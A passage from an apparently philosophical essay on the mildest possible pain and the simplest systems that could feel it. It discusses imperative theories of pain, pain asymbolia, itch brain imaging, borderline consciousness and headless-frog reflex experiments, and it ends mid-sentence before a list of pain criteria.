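Legrain and colleagues allow that some neurons may respond only to painful stimuli, but argue that scans cannot separate these neurons from the many others around them. Researchers have since used better comparisons to look for a signal specific to pain. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* reports a candidate in a fold of cortex that partly covers the insula. *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses* notes that some researchers still believe part of the "pain matrix" is specific to pain, but that other senses can activate almost all of the matrix.

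Other researchers have compared people with one another. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* found that brain responses to painful stimuli were related to how sensitive a person is to pain. Responses to touches, sounds and lights were also related to sensitivity to those stimuli, but less closely. Some of this may come from people who give high ratings to everything. *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* found that variation in people's brain responses was related to how well they tell stronger pains from weaker ones. The relationship was closer for pain than for other senses, even when the stimuli felt equally intense. But a painful stimulus may take more attention than an equally intense sound, and the researchers did not ask people how much each stimulus stood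 out.

The results are less encouraging for mild sensations. *Pain is what you think* compared painful heat with harmless heat and found no overall difference in how brain areas were connected, although individuals differed. It recommends that future experiments include strong pain. A signal that appeared only in strong pain would be useful in a hospital but would not help find the weakest sensation that counts as pain.

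If researchers find a signal for pain that is independent of salience, it will count against step 2. Pain would then involve more than the power to seize attention, and a simple system could have that power without the rest.

### Commands to scratch and commands to protect

Care of the body seems more closely tied to pain than attention is. A flash of light can seize attention, but it doesn't make anyone protect part of their body. The imperative theory explains the connection by treating what a sensation makes a person want to do as part of the sensation. In *The Imperative View of Pain*, Bain (2011) sets out and criticises the versions that Colin Klein and Richard Hall published in 2007 and 2008.

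Hall was concerned mainly with itches. Scratching seems to be the right response to an itch, and nobody has to learn this by observing people with itches. Hall explains this by saying that an itch contains the command "Scratch!" A pain in a broken ankle similarly contains a command not to put weight on the ankle. The command comes from unconscious processes that deal with threats to the body, and the person experiences it as a sensation. Hall thinks that a pain also contains information about what is wrong with the body. Klein thinks that a pain consists only of the command, so on Klein's view prompting care of the body is almost what a pain is.

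The philosopher Maura Tumulty objected that pains and itches respond differently to obedience. If an itch commands scratching, scratching should end it, and usually does. But a person who obeys the pain in a broken ankle by keeping all weight off it still feels the ankle throb. Klein replied that some commands stay in force while people obey them. Bain's example is "Keep an eye out for wolves!", which a shepherd must keep obeying after looking around once. On this reply, scratching can complete what an itch commands, but the pain in the ankle commands continued protection, so it can persist while the person obeys.

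The reply explains why an ankle goes on hurting, but the two kinds of order do not correspond to itches and pains. Straightening a sock ends the discomfort of the seam at once, and pulling a hand off a thorn often ends most of the pain, but a mosquito bite may itch again a minute after the person scratches it.

Tumulty also asked what a pain could command when a person has no control over the part that hurts, such as a kidney with a stone in it. A pain in an amputee's missing hand is even harder to explain. In *Imperativism*, a blog post about a later book, Klein says this was one reason for changing the theory, which first described pains as commands to limit movement and now describes them as commands to protect part of the body. An amputee can't protect a missing hand, but people can still feel moved to try to follow orders they know are impossible.

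A review of Klein's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the general form of the command:

Keep B from E (with priority P)!

Here B is a part of the body, E is what threatens it, and P is the command's urgency, which Klein explains as its rank against other goals. Klein compares the command to a general's standing order to protect a bridge from infantry, which applies whether or not anyone is attacking. For the sock seam, the command would be something like "Keep the toe from rubbing", with a very low priority.

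According to the same review, Klein thinks mild pains do not feel bad, although they still motivate people to protect themselves. On this view, suffering is a response to some pains and not a part of pain itself. The mildest pain could therefore be milder than the IASP's definition allows, since a slight urge to protect a toe could be a pain even if it didn't bother the person who felt it.

### Objections to the command theory

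Bain thinks it is unclear what pains are supposed to command. If the command in an ankle pain is "stop putting weight on this", it makes no sense when the person is already lying down. Klein's point about standing orders does not help, because the command assumes the person is doing something they are not. "Don't put weight on this" avoids the difficulty but is no longer specific to pain. A person at the edge of a cliff feels a strong urge not to step forward, and stepping forward would cause injury, but the urge isn't a pain. Klein's later wording, "protect this part", applies to one part of the body, so it excludes the cliff case, but it does not obviously exclude the discomfort of sitting too long in one position.

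Bain also asks why the command should mention only some of the things people do when they are hurt. Someone who bangs a shin pulls the leg back, yelps, grimaces and rubs the shin. Pulling back avoids more harm, and rubbing tends the shin, but yelping does neither. Anyone who includes all of these in the command needs to explain what they have in common without just calling them the things people do when in pain. The phrase "care of the body" in step 2 has the same problem, since it covers rubbing, guarding, scratching and wiping with no account of why they belong together.

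Bain's main objection is that commands do not explain urges. A five-year-old may order a parent to go to bed without dinner, and the parent will feel no urge to obey. A person might well feel an urge to obey a police officer's order, but the order would cause the urge rather than be the urge itself. Commands are not unpleasant in themselves either. An imperativist can say that commands from the body are special because they do consist in urges and do feel bad, but then the comparison with ordinary commands no longer explains anything.

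The reviewer of Klein's book adds that the theory applies too easily to other sensations. A bright light makes a person look away and a foul smell makes them back off, so these sensations could be described as commands too. The reviewer thinks that pains work more directly, by capturing attention, preparing certain movements and rewarding the person for making them, and that they often do this by hurting. If so, a very mild pain that did not hurt would lack much of pain's usual means of getting people to act.

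A reader of Klein's post raised a related problem. A soldier who decides that an order is illegitimate loses the motive to obey it, but a person running from a wolf on an injured ankle will limp even after deciding that the ankle doesn't matter. In this respect, the pain is more like a push out of a plane than an order to jump. Klein replied that people accept their bodies' authority because they care about their bodies, and that this care comes before any reasoning, so a person could ignore the command only by ceasing to care about the body.

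### People who feel pain and do not protect themselves

Pain asymbolia may be what happens when people stop caring about their bodies. Patients with this condition, which usually follows a stroke, say that a pinprick or a burn hurts, but they do not pull away or grimace, and they often smile or laugh. If they really are in pain, pain can occur without any care for the body.

Nikola Grahek, whose 2007 book made asymbolia well known among philosophers, believed what the patients said. He concluded that the sensation of pain is by itself "powerless to move the body and mind in any way", and that people normally act on it because other processes in the brain give it emotional significance. If Grahek is right, neither attention nor self-care is necessary for pain.

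Klein agrees that the patients feel pain but thinks they have lost more than the usual response to it. In the case reports, they also seem indifferent to loud noises, to someone threatening them with a hammer and to an approaching truck. Klein infers that they no longer care about their bodies, so they still receive the commands, but the commands have no authority for them. He recalls a similar experience at 13, when he was given morphine for a broken ankle. He still felt the pain, but neither it nor anything else seemed to matter. His explanation predicts that people have pains that do not motivate them only when they have also stopped caring about their bodies more generally.

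The philosopher Manolo Martínez, who has written with Klein, thinks in *Grahek-Style Imperativism* that this cannot be the whole explanation, because signals can be disruptive even when nobody cares what they are about. He compares them to text messages about stolen bicycles. Someone with no interest in bicycles can easily disregard one message but not hundreds, just as a tune stuck in someone's head can make it hard to work. Patients with asymbolia seem to ignore repeated pricks without effort. So if they feel pain, it also doesn't hold their attention as pain usually does, and indifference to the body doesn't obviously explain that.

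The patients may also be wrong to call the sensation a pain. Martínez points out that before their strokes they had felt its sensory quality only as part of ordinary pains, so they naturally use the same word when that quality occurs without the rest. Some of them are less certain than Grahek's account suggests. Bain quotes one who said, "It hurts indeed, but I don't really know what that is." Martínez cites two works from 2023 that deny asymbolic pain is pain, but Duval and Klein have since argued against this view. Bain suspects that the ordinary concept of pain may be too imprecise to settle such a strange case.

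The neurological evidence does not settle the question either. Klein describes asymbolia as a rare consequence of damage to the insula, and such damage is not enough to produce it. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides of the brain, yet still pulled away from painful stimuli, cried out and suffered from them, sometimes excessively. Philosophers rely on a small number of case reports, so exactly what those patients said and did matters a good deal.

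Asymbolia therefore leaves open whether a being must care for its body to feel pain. It also does not support the claim that attention and self-care are sufficient for pain, because patients with asymbolia show neither.

### Five everyday sensations

Everyday sensations are a better test of the two marks together, because people know what they feel like and have words for them. The answers below are rough and assume each sensation is in its ordinary form.

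| Sensation | Does it seize attention? | Does it prompt care of the body? | Would people call it a pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itch from a mosquito bite | Yes | Yes, scratching | Usually not |
| Full bladder | Yes, more and more | Yes, if emptying it counts | Not unless it is very full |
| Crumb in the eye | Yes | Yes, blinking and rubbing | Some would |
| Ache noticed only on reflection | No | Often not | Yes |
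| Headache that no action relieves | Yes | Perhaps, but nothing that helps | Yes |

The itch meets both marks, although the nerve-fibre experiments suggest that it is a separate sensation from pain. A full bladder meets them too, unless "care of the body" excludes relieving an internal pressure. That exclusion would be odd, since much of scratching and wiping is also getting rid of something that irritates the body. Klein classes hunger and thirst with pain as commands that keep the body in balance, and they also take over a person's attention until the person acts on them.

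A crumb on the cornea is a harder case. It can sting or merely feel gritty, and either way the eye waters and the person blinks and rubs it. These marks therefore cannot show whether a borderline sensation has become a pain, which a mark of the least pain is supposed to do. Blinking and watering are also partly reflexes, so they might occur even in a person who felt nothing.

The last two sensations are pains that lack one of the marks or have it only doubtfully. A person working at a desk may notice a dull ache in the lower back only when a colleague mentions back trouble. The remark, rather than the ache, drew the person's attention, even if the ache was not a pain until the person noticed it. The person may then decide it is nothing and go on working, so the ache may not prompt any care either.

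A bad headache seizes attention. Klein says that it commands people to protect their heads, even if doing so achieves nothing, and some people with migraine do lie still in a dark room. The reviewer of Klein's book doubts that a migraine commands anything, since it is unclear how to protect a head from one. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, treats lowering the blinds and taking a painkiller as attempts to silence the pain, not to deal with damage to the body. People have good reason to silence a command that keeps repeating when they cannot obey it. On this view, the headache prompts the person to relieve the headache rather than to care for the head.

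Loosening the marks to include the headache and the ache makes the problem with itches worse. Suppose a pain only has to be the kind of sensation that tends to draw attention and gives at least a slight urge to do something about it. The ache in the back probably qualifies, but so do hunger, a stuffy nose, a tight collar and the wish to yawn. A stricter version requires the sensation to compel the person's attention and the person to protect the affected part. This excludes most of these sensations but also many mild pains, which is a serious problem because the mildest pains are the ones in question.

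### What else a pain might need

The two marks therefore need a further condition to separate pains from itches and other discomforts. Klein suggests that the urge must be to protect the affected part, not to scratch it. This excludes most itches, and an observer can often see the difference, as with the scratching and wiping of mice. But looking away from a bright light protects the eyes and shifting in a chair protects the skin from pressure, and neither has to involve pain.

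Unpleasantness is another candidate, since the IASP already includes it in its definition of pain. It would exclude a sensation that a person noticed and acted on without minding, such as the light touch of a hair on the cheek, but not itches, which are unpleasant by definition. In Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward's version of the imperative theory, an unpleasant experience commands less of itself. Martínez objects that people in pain respond primarily to a threat to the body, and that the wish to be rid of the pain comes from other mental states, such as anxiety. Even if Barlassina and Hayward are right, they intend their account to cover unpleasant experiences in general, so it would not separate a pain from an itch or from nausea.

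Some philosophers add a condition about the sensation itself. Bain holds that a pain in the foot presents the foot as being in a bad state, whether or not it is. Martínez has also defended a mixed view, on which a pain has both a command and a sensory part, roughly "there's something going on in my leg". A case studied by Markus Ploner and colleagues suggests that the sensory part matters. They stimulated the affected side of a stroke patient's body strongly enough to have hurt on the other side. The patient called the feeling "clearly unpleasant" and wanted to avoid it, but denied that it was even a slight pain. He could place it only somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder, and none of the usual words for pain, such as "burning", fitted it.

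This patient had an unpleasant sensation that he noticed and wanted to escape, but he did not call it a pain. He is only one patient, and Bain mentions that Klein could say the patient was in pain but failed to recognise it because the usual sensory quality was missing. But anyone who accepts what asymbolia patients report has reason to accept his report too. Together, the two conditions suggest that what people recognise as pain is largely a sensory quality, which normally comes with unpleasantness and an urge to act but can occur without them.

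A condition about sensory quality separates pains from itches better than the other conditions do, but it is the hardest to apply to the mildest pains. The person with the sock may be unable to tell whether the sensation has that quality. An animal's behaviour does not show the quality at all, so an observer who sees an animal guard a leg needs some other reason to think the leg hurts.

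## Whether a mild sensation needs only a simple system

An observer who can't tell from an animal's behaviour whether its leg hurts might argue that a pain no worse than a slightly stiff neck would need only a very small nervous system. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. A barely painful sensation is a slight thing.
2. A slight thing needs little machinery to produce it.
3. Simple systems have that much machinery.
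4. So simple systems can have a barely painful sensation.

Premise 1 is true if "slight" means weak. But a weak sensation need not be simple, and premise 2 is plausible only for simple sensations. Nobody can check premise 3 without knowing how complex a system must be to feel a faint pain, and premise 2 does not specify this.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

The mildest pain, the pain with the fewest features a person could pick out, and the simplest system that can feel pain are three separate minimums. The inference that a mild pain needs only a simple system works only if all three occur together.

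In people, the mildness of a sensation is often a poor guide to its simplicity. A faint ache can sit behind the left shoulder blade, throb slowly and feel duller than it did yesterday. Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, ranks experiences by how much they contain, from the sight of a whole room down to the experience of darkness or silence. Darkness is about as simple as an experience can be, but the total darkness of a deep cave is not a weak experience.

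A weak output does not show whether a system is simple or complicated. A radio playing quietly uses the same aerial, tuner and amplifier as it does at full volume, and a dripping tap can be just as quiet.

### What a human brain does during an itch

Itches are a useful test of premise 2 because researchers can cause fairly slight ones during a brain scan. In *The Functional Network Processing Acute Electrical Itch Stimuli in Humans*, Mochizuki, Hernandez and colleagues (2019) scanned 25 healthy people while passing short bursts of current through the skin of the left wrist. Everyone received the same 0.35 milliamps, but their ratings of the itch ranged from 1 to 8 out of 10, with an average of 4.3. Activity increased in the insula, the cingulate cortex, an area that processes touch, parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, areas that plan movement, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum.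 Activity did not rise or fall significantly with the rating in any region.

This does not quite show that a faint itch involves as much of the brain as a strong one. The results describe the whole group, whose average itch was moderate. The study had 25 people and used a strict statistical test, so it could also have missed a real relationship between brain activity and itch rating. *Itch Matrixes* (Najafi, Misery and colleagues, 2021) cites other scans in which activity in the touch areas and the insula rose with the strength of the itch. A weak itch may therefore produce less activity than a strong one, but none of these results suggests that it comes from a small circuit of its own.

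In one of Mochizuki and colleagues' measurements, people who felt a stronger itch had weaker coupling between activity in the back of the insula and activity in the basal ganglia. One explanation they consider is that this connection helps the brain suppress itch signals in the spinal cord. If so, an itch may sometimes be faint because the brain is doing more to suppress it.

Many brain regions can be active even when nothing touches the skin. *Contagious itch* describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures of mosquito bites and skin diseases while concentrating on the same parts of their own bodies. They felt itchier than they did with other pictures, and activity rose in regions from the prefrontal cortex to the cerebellum. Some of this activity may have come from the effort of imagining.

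According to *Central circuit mechanisms of itch*, researchers think that the brain's touch areas register where, when and how strongly something itches, that motor areas plan the scratching, and that parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex handle emotion and motivation. Even a mild itch has a location, is slightly annoying and makes a person want to scratch, so it probably needs more than one of these areas.

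None of this shows that a faint feeling requires all of these regions. A region can be active during an itch without helping to produce the feeling, as the motor areas may be. The patient described earlier still suffered from painful stimuli after extensive damage to the insula and the cingulate cortex. So premise 2 may still be true. But people can't feel how much brain activity an itch takes, so their impression that something so slight must be easy to produce is not evidence that it is.

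### Range and resolution

Welfare Footprint distinguishes between the range and the resolution of a being's capacity for pain. Range is how strong its pains can get, and resolution is how finely it can tell their strengths apart. A small nervous system has fewer distinguishable states than a large one, so we can reasonably guess that a simple animal's pain has low resolution. The claim that its range is also narrow is a further guess.

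If an animal had only one level of pain, either on or off, its least pain would also be its greatest. Calling this pain mild because it is the least the animal can feel would be no more justified than calling it severe because it is the most. The animal's behaviour would not show how bad the pain was either, since it would pull away whenever the pain was on, whether mild or severe.

An animal with ten levels of pain could respond in more ways. It might shift its weight at level 2, stop eating at level 6 and abandon its shelter at level 9. An observer could work out from this which pains were worse than others, and perhaps how many levels there were. But the observer would not know how the levels were spaced or the intensity of the strongest pain, R. The mildest pain would have intensity R/10 if the levels were evenly spaced, but it could also be nine-tenths as strong as the strongest.

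Whether the animal with ten levels has milder pains than the animal with one depends on how extra levels change the scale. The philosopher Henry Shevlin described two possibilities in an unpublished draft. Extra levels could divide up a fixed range, which is the compression account, or extend the range, which is the expansion account. The table applies both accounts to the two animals, assuming equal steps and a greatest pain of 10 for the animal with ten levels.

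| Animal | Least pain | Greatest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | 1 | 10 |
| One level, on the compression account | 10 | 10 |
| One level, on the expansion account | 1 | 1 |

The idea that a mild pain needs only a simple system fits the expansion account, on which the simplest animal that feels pain feels only mild pain. On the compression account, that animal has no mild pains. Mild pain would then be a refinement that needs extra mechanisms, and feeling a sock seam as mildly painful would be evidence of a sophisticated nervous system. There is no reason to prefer either account.

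An animal's choices can show how its pains compare with its other feelings, but not how they compare with a person's. Suppose an animal values food at 5 and a shock at −3. It accepts the shock to get the food, because the total of 2 is better than the 0 it would get from having neither. If all its feelings were a hundred times weaker, the total would be 0.02, and it would still make the same choice. In general, multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the best choice unchanged.

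Klein and Martínez's ranking account of intensity has the same limit. It could rank an animal's pain above its hunger, and if the animal had only those two drives, the pain would outrank everything else. But the ranking would not show whether the pain was more like a burn or a sock seam.

### What intense pain might cost a small animal

Alonso and Schuck-Paim, who developed the distinction between range and resolution, look to evolution for a way to estimate how strong simple animals' pains are. They ask how feeling helps and harms an animal's chances of survival and reproduction. Detecting damage and learning to avoid it may not require any feeling, so feeling must provide some other benefit, such as letting an animal weigh very different needs against each other.

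Those benefits depend on how an animal lives. An animal that dies within days, or that can do little except move forwards and back, has few chances to use what it learns from pain. The energy needed for feeling may also be a greater burden on a small animal. Alonso and Schuck-Paim think basic feelings in large brains may depend on fairly compact structures, but that similar circuits could use a substantial share of a tiny animal's energy.

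Intense pain can force an animal to drop everything else in an emergency, which may save its life. But severe pain that continues can interfere with feeding, reproduction and the immune system. An animal with few competing needs might get the same benefit from mild pain without these harms, as long as the pain took priority over its other needs. On this reasoning, a simple animal that feels pain probably feels only mild pain.

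Even if this is right, it does not support the idea that a mild pain needs only a simple system. It implies only that *if* a simple animal feels pain, the pain is probably mild. It does not imply that a simple animal can feel pain because pain can be mild. Similarly, if a village has a cinema, the cinema is probably small, but that does not make it likely that the village has one. Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat the presence of feeling and the strength of pain as separate questions, each with its own drawbacks and benefits.

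The assumption that stronger pain needs more energy is also uncertain. In vertebrates, stronger pain tends to go with more activity in the nerve pathways and brain. But those comparisons are between pains in similar nervous systems, so they do not show that a severe pain in a tiny brain would need more energy than a mild one in a large brain. A slight itch in a person probably involves far more neurons than a worm has in its whole body.

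A reader of Alonso and Schuck-Paim's work illustrated the difficulty with two imaginary creatures, Dolores and Mildred. Each belongs to a species whose only feeling is pain when close to starving, which is severe for Dolores and mild for Mildred. Because no other feeling competes with this pain, both put finding food above everything, and either might be so preoccupied with hunger that she forgets to drink. The reader also asked why a worse feeling should take more energy than a milder one.

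Alonso and Schuck-Paim accepted much of this, replying that if Dolores's pain is no greater a biological burden than Mildred's, evolution may not favour either creature. They claim only that some ways of producing very intense pain may involve more of the animal, and that nobody should assume intense pain is necessary or that it carries no burden. This reply is fair, but it leaves little of the case for expecting mild pain in simple animals until someone measures these burdens.

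### The case for widespread intense pain

Some writers expect intense pain even in very simple animals. Injured animals often thrash and struggle as a person in agony would, and an animal that felt only mild discomfort might not do enough to save itself. Richard Dawkins has suggested that a less intelligent animal may need more pain to learn the same lesson. Some also suggest that the share of a nervous system devoted to pain matters more than the system's size. An animal whose 10,000 neurons all processed pain might then suffer more than one that used 10,000 of its 10 million neurons for pain, because it would experience nothing else.

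These arguments are no more secure than the case for mild pain. A violent reaction may be a reflex, or a sign that the animal responds strongly to weak feelings. A simple animal could also learn a lasting lesson from mild pain if each experience of it had a large effect on later behaviour. Even if pain filled the mind of the animal with 10,000 neurons, it might still be faint, just as a dim grey light can fill someone's whole view.

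Counting neurons does not help without a rule for turning the count into an intensity. Suppose intensity is proportional to Nˣ, where N is the number of neurons, and compare a person with an animal that has a millionth as many. If x is 0, the two can feel equally intense pain. If x is 1, the animal's pain is a millionth as intense as the person's, and if x is 2, it is a trillionth. Researchers have not agreed on a value of x, or even that intensity depends on N in this way.

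Defenders of the view that intense pain is widespread accept that the simplest possible creature that suffers probably doesn't suffer much, just as the first eyes did little more than detect light. But real animals, even small ones, may be far more complex than the simplest creature that could feel pain, and many of them see quite well. This is a reason to doubt that any living animal can feel only the mildest pain.

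### All or nothing

In *Feeling vs. Moving* (2022), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejects the idea that a faint pain is a short step up from no pain, which the inference from mild sensations to simple systems suggests. Feelings vary in strength and duration, he argues, but a being either has the capacity to feel something, "be it ever so faint or brief", or lacks it. He thinks that most invertebrates probably have this capacity and that plants and bacteria do not.

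If Harnad is right, a simple animal that felt only the least pain would have the capacity to feel as truly as a person does. Making the pain milder would not reduce what the animal needs in order to feel it. This does not make pain in simple animals unlikely, since the capacity to feel might require very little.

Lee (2020) separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether sentience comes in degrees, whether it is discrete or continuous, and whether the concept is vague or sharp. Harnad denies that the capacity to feel comes in degrees. Other philosophers disagree about vagueness, in particular whether there could be a creature that neither definitely feels something nor definitely feels nothing.

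In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that some creatures are probably borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases. Schwitzgebel sets aside the first two options and argues against a sharp line. Most scientific theories explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns, and no theory gives a reason to draw the line at one exact amount.

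### The luminous penny

One defence of a sharp line, which Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View, closely resembles the step from mildness to simplicity. Having one penny is definitely different from having none, although it makes almost no difference to what a person can buy. Consciousness might likewise begin with a tiny amount. A sea anemone might have only a barely felt impulse to withdraw from something harmful, while a person has vastly more consciousness.

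Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find an animal with only a tiny amount of experience. A lizard sees well, so if it has any visual experience, this presumably includes much of what its eyes can detect, not just one grey dot. It would be equally strange if the lizard were conscious but had no visual experience. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, which also have fairly rich senses. The search for a system with so little experience therefore continues down to something like a thermostat, which registers only "too cold" or "okay". Anyone who stops earlier has to accept that an animal with detailed senses could have almost no experience.

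Schwitzgebel's objection works well against the idea that a simple animal's whole experience is tiny. It is less effective against the idea that the animal's pain is mild, because it concerns how much an experience contains, not how strong it is. A lizard could see its surroundings in detail and never feel more than a slight ache. But the objection fully applies to anyone who defends the original inference by imagining an animal with almost no experience and supposing that its pain must be equally slight.

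### Borderline feelings

Tye agrees with Schwitzgebel that the physical processes behind consciousness have vague boundaries, but denies that consciousness itself does. Tye's example is a dentist who starts to drill before the anaesthetic has fully worked. The patient feels something in the tooth and can't say whether it is pain or pressure. The kind of feeling is indeterminate, but the patient definitely feels something. The sock seam may be a similar case.

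According to Tye, nobody can imagine a borderline case of feeling anything at all. A person who strains to hear a very faint tone and isn't sure it is there still hears something, namely silence. Tye supports this with an experiment in which people judged one long silence to be longer than two short ones that together lasted as long. The same illusion occurs with sounds, which suggests that people hear silences rather than merely fail to hear sounds.

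If consciousness has no borderline cases and every physical process that might explain it does, consciousness can't be any of those processes. It would also be very strange if something so definite had suddenly appeared at some point in evolution. To solve these problems, Tye proposes that a basic ingredient of consciousness, written "consciousness*", is already present in the smallest particles of matter. A larger system becomes conscious only when it definitely has the right organisation, which Tye thinks involves sharing information widely among processes such as memory and planning. A system that is a borderline case of this organisation is therefore not conscious at all.

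Tye's view puts an ingredient of consciousness in every particle, but it does not make faint pain very common, because the ingredient by itself is not a pain or any other particular feeling. Tye finds it hard to believe that thermometers are conscious, and thinks that calling them only "a little bit conscious" makes this no easier to believe. On his view, a simple animal without the right organisation would therefore feel nothing, rather than slight pain.

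Schwitzgebel has a persuasive answer to the objection that we can't imagine a borderline feeling. People try to imagine what it would be like, but there is nothing it is definitely like, so they imagine either a definite feeling or none. Their failure comes from this method and isn't evidence that borderline cases don't exist. If Schwitzgebel is right, some animals that guard an injured leg may be neither definitely in pain nor definitely not in pain. The question of which system is the simplest that can feel the mildest pain would then have no exact answer, even for someone who knew everything about every nervous system.

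In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) also rejects a sharp line. He leans towards the view that experience is conspicuous in three evolutionary lines and exists in "fainter but real forms" in other groups of animals. "Faint" is ambiguous here, because a faint pain can be either a definite experience of low intensity, like a slight ache in a person, or a state that is only partly an experience. Godfrey-Smith says it is unclear whether some of these states are versions of felt experience or merely a bit like it.

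These two kinds of faintness need not occur together. Schwitzgebel suggests that borderline states might occur in people too, for example when an image appears so briefly that they can't tell whether they saw it. The image could be very bright. Similarly, a simple animal might have a state that is only borderline felt but would count as severe pain if it counted as felt. Schwitzgebel considers the possibility that less vivid experiences are closer to the borderline, but prefers not to rely on it. If that were true, it would provide part of the missing connection between mildness and simplicity, but the mildest pains in the simplest animals would also be the least certain to be felt.

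## Self-care behaviour in decapitated frogs, crustaceans and insects

Many animals wipe, rub or guard a harmed part of the body. Decapitated frogs also wipe acid from their skin, and they are the hardest case for the natural interpretation that the harmed part hurts.

### The headless frog

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on frogs he had decapitated. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Alexander Klein, 2016) describes how later physiologists repeated the most famous one. (Alexander Klein is not the Colin Klein who thinks pains are commands.) The physiologists destroyed a frog's brain with a needle, hung the frog from a hook and touched its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wiped the spot with one foot. They washed off the acid, waited five minutes, amputated that foot and applied the acid again. The frog usually wiped with its other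 foot, or rubbed its thigh against any nearby surface, instead of waving the stump.

Pflüger also tied a small board to a headless frog's ankle to keep the leg still. The frog kept pushing his fingers away with its other hind foot and eventually stripped off the board.

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own. The philosopher Hermann Lotze, whose essay on instinct Pflüger had attacked, replied in a review reprinted in his *Kleine Schriften*. He argued that the frog's nervous system had learned such movements before the operation and could carry them out mechanically afterwards.

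Headless frogs make some movements they can hardly have practised. If an experimenter lays one on its back, holds a leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises its other leg into the same odd position to wipe the acid away. The spinal cord therefore can't just store a separate habit for each situation. But it might contain a general rule for bringing a foot to an irritated spot, which would work even in positions the frog had never been in.

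What a frog can do depends on how much of its brain is left. Without its cerebral hemispheres it can still jump, swim and keep its balance, but it does none of this unprompted and has to be fed by hand. If it also loses the parts of the brain down to the cerebellum, it can't jump. If the cut is below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, the frog can't breathe for itself or turn over when on its back. But in 1871 William Rutherford reported that such a frog still finds another way to wipe off acid after losing the foot it prefers.

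### Whether the spinal cord feels anything

The English writer and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who sided with Pflüger, was confident that he could find in a headless frog any behaviour that people accepted as a sign of feeling. He thought these experiments forced people to accept either that headless frogs feel or that behaviour is not a sign of feeling in whole frogs.

In one experiment Lewes left a frog's brain intact and cut its spinal cord halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled away on its front legs and dragged its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if the hind legs had lost their will because they did not join in the first time, then the front legs had lost theirs because they did not join in the second time, although they were still connected to the brain.

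Thomas Huxley accepted that behaviour does not show that consciousness is in control. In 1874 he compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to drive the engine. But he still denied that the spinal cord is conscious. He argued that people lose consciousness after a serious injury to the front of the brain, so a person's spinal cord is presumably not conscious by itself, and a frog's is unlikely to be.

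Lewes replied that an animal stops breathing when it loses its medulla, but that this doesn't make the medulla the organ of breathing, since breathing also requires lungs. The spinal cord might also have feelings that don't reach the brain and so can't be reported. Huxley admitted that if anyone believed this, there was "no means of driving him from his position by logic".

According to Alexander Klein, no experiment ever settled the dispute. Physiologists came to treat the cord as a machine because research based on that assumption was productive. The modern view that a headless frog feels nothing is therefore partly a convention, though a reasonable one. People with severed spinal cords may pull their feet away when someone tickles their soles, even though they say they feel nothing there. Lewes could say that a second consciousness in the cord feels the tickle, but nobody, including the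 patient, has any other reason to believe in it.

Lewes's choice is also less stark than it looks, because a sign can be useful without being infallible. Klein borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a library catalogue, in which a card is good evidence that the book is on the shelf even though librarians sometimes leave the card in place after the book has gone. Similarly, wiping could be good evidence of pain in frogs with brains and poor evidence in frogs without them. But an observer would then need some other reason to think that wiping is good evidence of pain in a particular kind of animal, and it is in doubt whether prawns and insects are animals of that kind.

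### Scratching dogs and learning rats

Charles Sherrington described similar behaviour in dogs in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). After he cut a dog's spinal cord in the neck, tickling the skin of its back or flank made the hind leg on that side scratch four or five times a second. Weak electric pulses through a fine needle, which Sherrington called an electric flea, had the same effect, and the leg kept roughly the same rhythm no matter how fast the pulses came.

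If he then applied a harmful stimulus to the foot of the scratching leg, the dog stopped scratching and pulled the leg up. In the spinal cord, the response to a harmful stimulus therefore overrides the response to a tickle. This looks like one command outranking another, which is how Colin Klein and Martínez explain the intensity of pain, but here it happens without the brain.

A spinal cord cut off from the brain can also support learning. *Animal Pain* (Allen, 2004) describes experiments in which Grau and colleagues cut rats' spinal cords in the neck, so that shocks to the hind legs sent no signals to the brain. The rats still learned to associate other stimuli with the shocks. They learned less about a stimulus that had already occurred many times without a shock, and a more noticeable stimulus could prevent them from learning about a less noticeable one. In intact animals, researchers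 usually explain both effects by attention.

If they are right about what attention does, an isolated cord can favour one stimulus over another as attention does, and it can also direct care to the body. It then has both marks in step 2 of the argument, as long as "seizes attention" means a change in processing and not an experience. Anyone who thinks the cord feels nothing should therefore deny that these marks are sufficient for pain.

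### Criteria meant to rule out reflexes

Researchers who study animal pain now look for behaviour that a reflex could not produce. In 2014 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published 14 criteria for animal pain, and *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (Irvine, 2020) examines them one by one. The criteria follow from two principles. The first is that a harmful event should affect the whole animal, and differently from a harmless event. Evidence for this includes limping and guarding, rubbing or licking a wound. The second is that the event should change the animal's motivation. For example, the animal might avoid the place where it happened, or choose food that contains a painkiller, as lame chickens do.

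Birch and colleagues used eight criteria in a 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. Three concern anatomy: nociceptors, brain regions that combine information from different sources, and connections between the two. The fourth is that painkillers or anaesthetics change the animal's responses. The other four concern behaviour: trade-offs between harm and reward, flexible self-protection such as tending a wound, learning beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it, and valuing painkillers when injured. The more criteria an animal met, the stronger they judged the evidence.

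Neither list treats self-care as enough by itself. Researchers look for four further features that a simple reflex should lack:

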